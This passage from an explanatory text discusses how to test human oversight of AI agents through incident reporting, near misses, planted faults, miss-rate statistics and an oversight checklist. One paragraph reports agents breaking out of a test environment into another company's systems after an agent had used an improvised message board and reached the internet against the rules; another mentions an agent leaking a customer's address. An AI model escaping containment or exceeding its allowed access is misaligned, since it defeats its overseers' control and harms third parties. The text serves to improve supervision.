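People harmed by an agent may have no contract with its owner and may not know that the agent exists. Zhu and Cai argue that these people need their own channels for notice, challenge and remedy. For example, if an agent sends a customer's address to a stranger, a link to the agent's chat window does little to help the customer.

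Six days after its email to Services Australia, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Any employee can flag a case in which a model acted against its instructions or safety limits. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, OpenAI aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, including those in which OpenAI may have to notify someone outside the company, have no fixed timetable. An incident like the Medicare breach could therefore be among the slowest to become public. OpenAI could fix this by setting a separate deadline for warning the people affected, however long the full investigation takes.

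### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have done harm but did not, either by luck or because a safeguard worked. Near misses are more common than accidents and reveal many of the same weaknesses. People also tend to describe them more honestly, since nobody is looking for someone to punish.

In September 1977, 18 months before the accident at Three Mile Island, the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there also cut back the emergency cooling. They recognised the leak after about 20 minutes, and the reactor was running at low power, so little happened. An engineer at the company that had designed both reactors wrote memos urging it to give operators clearer instructions. The President's Commission found that no such instructions had reached Three Mile Island before the accident.

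In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In late May, an internal team had seen an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet against the rules. OpenAI later reported that the leaders who handled the July incident were not aware of the board or its significance. The security team had meanwhile rebuilt the server that held the board, which also erased the board and shows why teams should copy evidence before making urgent repairs.

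Every improper refund that the shop's supervisor cancelled with a minute to spare counts as a near miss. A reviewer should ask which safeguard worked, how much time was left, and whether it would also have worked at three in the morning. The number of reports is a poor measure of safety because it also rises when staff become more willing to report.

People report less if they expect punishment. Pilots in the United States can report mistakes in confidence to a NASA programme, and the FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. The waiver does not cover accidents or crimes. The Australian review suggested exploring similar protection for companies that report AI incidents and near misses. However, a company might report a reckless decision just to gain immunity, so the protection should stop authorities from using the report as evidence but leave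 them free to act on what they find by other means.

### Planting faults

Near misses are unpredictable, and an owner may not want to wait for one to find out whether supervision works. At airports, software occasionally adds the image of a weapon to the X-ray of an ordinary bag, then tells the screener that it was a test. The shop can run similar tests with invented customers and a bank account it owns, so that it doesn't lose any money.

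The tests should come at random times during ordinary work, and someone must be able to cancel them if a real emergency begins. Each test should reproduce the cause of a fault as well as its visible effect. Boeing's simulator sessions for MCAS left out the cause.

Each test measures whether the supervisor noticed the fault, how long they took to act, whether they did the right thing, and whether everything returned to normal afterwards. In these invented results from 40 planted faults, each column counts only the cases that passed the one before.

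| Planted fault | Tests | Noticed | Acted in time | Right action | Full recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent reports a refund that the provider rejected | 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Many small refunds to one address | 10 | 8 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Agent quotes last year's return policy | 10 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Refund display freezes | 10 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 40 | 28 | 21 | 18 | 16 |

The supervisors noticed 70% of the faults but dealt fully with only 40%. They usually missed the outdated policy, so the panel needs a way to detect it. Two of the four who reacted to the frozen display in time did the wrong thing, perhaps by restarting agents that were working normally. This suggests that supervisors need training.

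Supervisors also sometimes intervene wrongly when there is no fault, so the tests should include harmless but odd events, such as a genuine customer returning 12 identical coats. A supervisor who stops everything unusual would get a perfect score on planted faults but would also interrupt legitimate activity in everyday work.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a supervisor catches all 20 planted faults. The true miss rate could still be well above zero, because someone who misses one fault in ten will sometimes get through 20 without a miss. If the miss rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of no misses in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

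upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a supervisor catches every fault in 20 trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on their miss rate is about 14%. A supervisor who misses 14% of faults would still have about one chance in 20 of a perfect score. Dividing three by the number of trials approximates this limit, giving 15% here.

Turning the formula round gives the number of trials without a miss that an owner needs to support a claim:

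| Claim, at 95% confidence | Trials without a miss | Time at two tests a week |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate below 10% | 29 | 15 weeks |
| Below 5% | 59 | 7 months |
| Below 1% | 299 | Almost 3 years |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | 29 years |

A test that allows one miss needs 473 cases instead of 299 to support the 1% claim. In the invented results, the supervisors caught all ten rejected refunds, but by the same formula this shows only that their miss rate for that fault is below about 26%.

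The trials also have to be independent, and in practice they often aren't. To reach 300 trials quickly, an owner might plant ten faults in each of 30 shifts. If supervisors catch all ten on days when they are alert and miss most of them on days when they are tired, the 300 results carry little more information than 30. Thirty trials without a miss support an upper limit on the miss rate of only about 9.5%. Pooling results from several supervisors can also hide one who misses many faults among four who are excellent.

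Few owners can run 299 good tests, and many don't need to. How low the miss rate must be depends on how often faults occur and how much harm each one does. If improper refunds get past the automatic limits ten times a year and the supervisor misses one in ten, the shop loses one refund a year, and 29 tests are enough. But one missed overdose from a pain pump could kill someone. If the hospital can't run enough tests to show that staff would almost always catch an overdose, the pump needs an interlock so that safety doesn't depend on their catching it.

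### Rare and unfamiliar failures

Planted faults change how people behave, because people are more likely to miss things they rarely see. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search cluttered images for an object. The volunteers missed it 7% of the time when half the images contained it, but 30% of the time when only one image in 100 did. A supervisor who gets two planted faults a week may therefore stay more alert than one who sees a real fault once a year. The added alertness is good for safety, but the test results hold only for as long as the tests continue.

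Supervision is harder to test on unfamiliar faults. The statistics are valid only if the planted faults are a fair sample of future ones, but nobody can plant a fault they haven't thought of. A fault also stops being unfamiliar once a supervisor has seen it, so a shop with 12 supervisors gets at most 12 first encounters from each new fault. Even if all 12 supervisors caught it, the true miss rate could still be 22%.

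In 2015, leaked results showed that undercover investigators from the US Department of Homeland Security had got mock weapons or explosives past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. The investigators knew the system's weaknesses, so an ordinary smuggler would succeed far less often. But the screeners had been seeing planted images for years, and this had evidently not prepared them for the investigators' attempts.

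It helps a little if the owner asks outsiders to invent faults, uses near misses from other companies, and reports supervisors' first encounters with a fault separately from repeats. It also helps to test whether supervisors pause the agents when they see something they can't explain, rather than whether they can diagnose a specific fault. Pausing could work even for a fault that nobody has imagined.

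### A checklist from the 2026 oversight framework

Gaube and colleagues offer a definition of human oversight that works well as a checklist, although they did not test it as one. It describes oversight as a deliberate activity, often spread across several people, in which they monitor a system and intervene to reduce risk. Each part suggests something to look for:

| Part of the definition | Question for the shop | Evidence |
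|---|---|---|
| Deliberate | Has someone been given the job for every hour that the agents run? | The staff rota, compared with the agents' running times |
| Distributed | Does news of a fault reach the people who can correct it? | A planted fault, followed from the panel to the developer |
| Monitoring | What standard does the supervisor compare the agents with? | Written thresholds, and the date when someone last reviewed them |
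| Intervention | Can the supervisor recognise a problem and stop it? | Results of planted faults, and logs of stop commands that took effect |
| Effectiveness | Is harm rarer or less severe as a result? | Losses with and without the supervisor |

OpenAI's test would have failed the monitoring question. It had the data, but nobody compared the agent's actions with any standard until weeks later.

Gaube and colleagues divide effectiveness into three increasingly demanding forms, each of which needs a different test. The first is handover, which means that a person can take over when the machine fails. The shop can test this by switching off an agent without warning and checking whether its customers still get correct answers. The second is error detection, which the shop can test by planting faults. The third is synergy, which means that people and AI do better together than either does alone.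 To test it, the shop would have to give the same set of cases to the agents, to the supervisors and to both together. A team can pass the error-detection test but fail the synergy test if the supervisors wrongly change too many good decisions.

When a test fails, the framework's division into human, technical and organisational factors helps to find the cause. Retraining would solve the problem if the supervisor missed the frozen display because they had never learned to recognise one, but not if the panel failed to mark the old figures or the supervisor was covering for a sick colleague.

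The last question in the table is the most important and the hardest to answer, because it requires knowing what would have happened without the supervisor. For small refunds, the shop could leave the agents unsupervised on some randomly chosen evenings, with a low spending cap, and compare the losses with those on supervised evenings. Nobody could do that with a pain pump or an airliner, so the evidence has to come from simulators and planted faults. These are least informative about the rare failures that people most want supervisors to catch.
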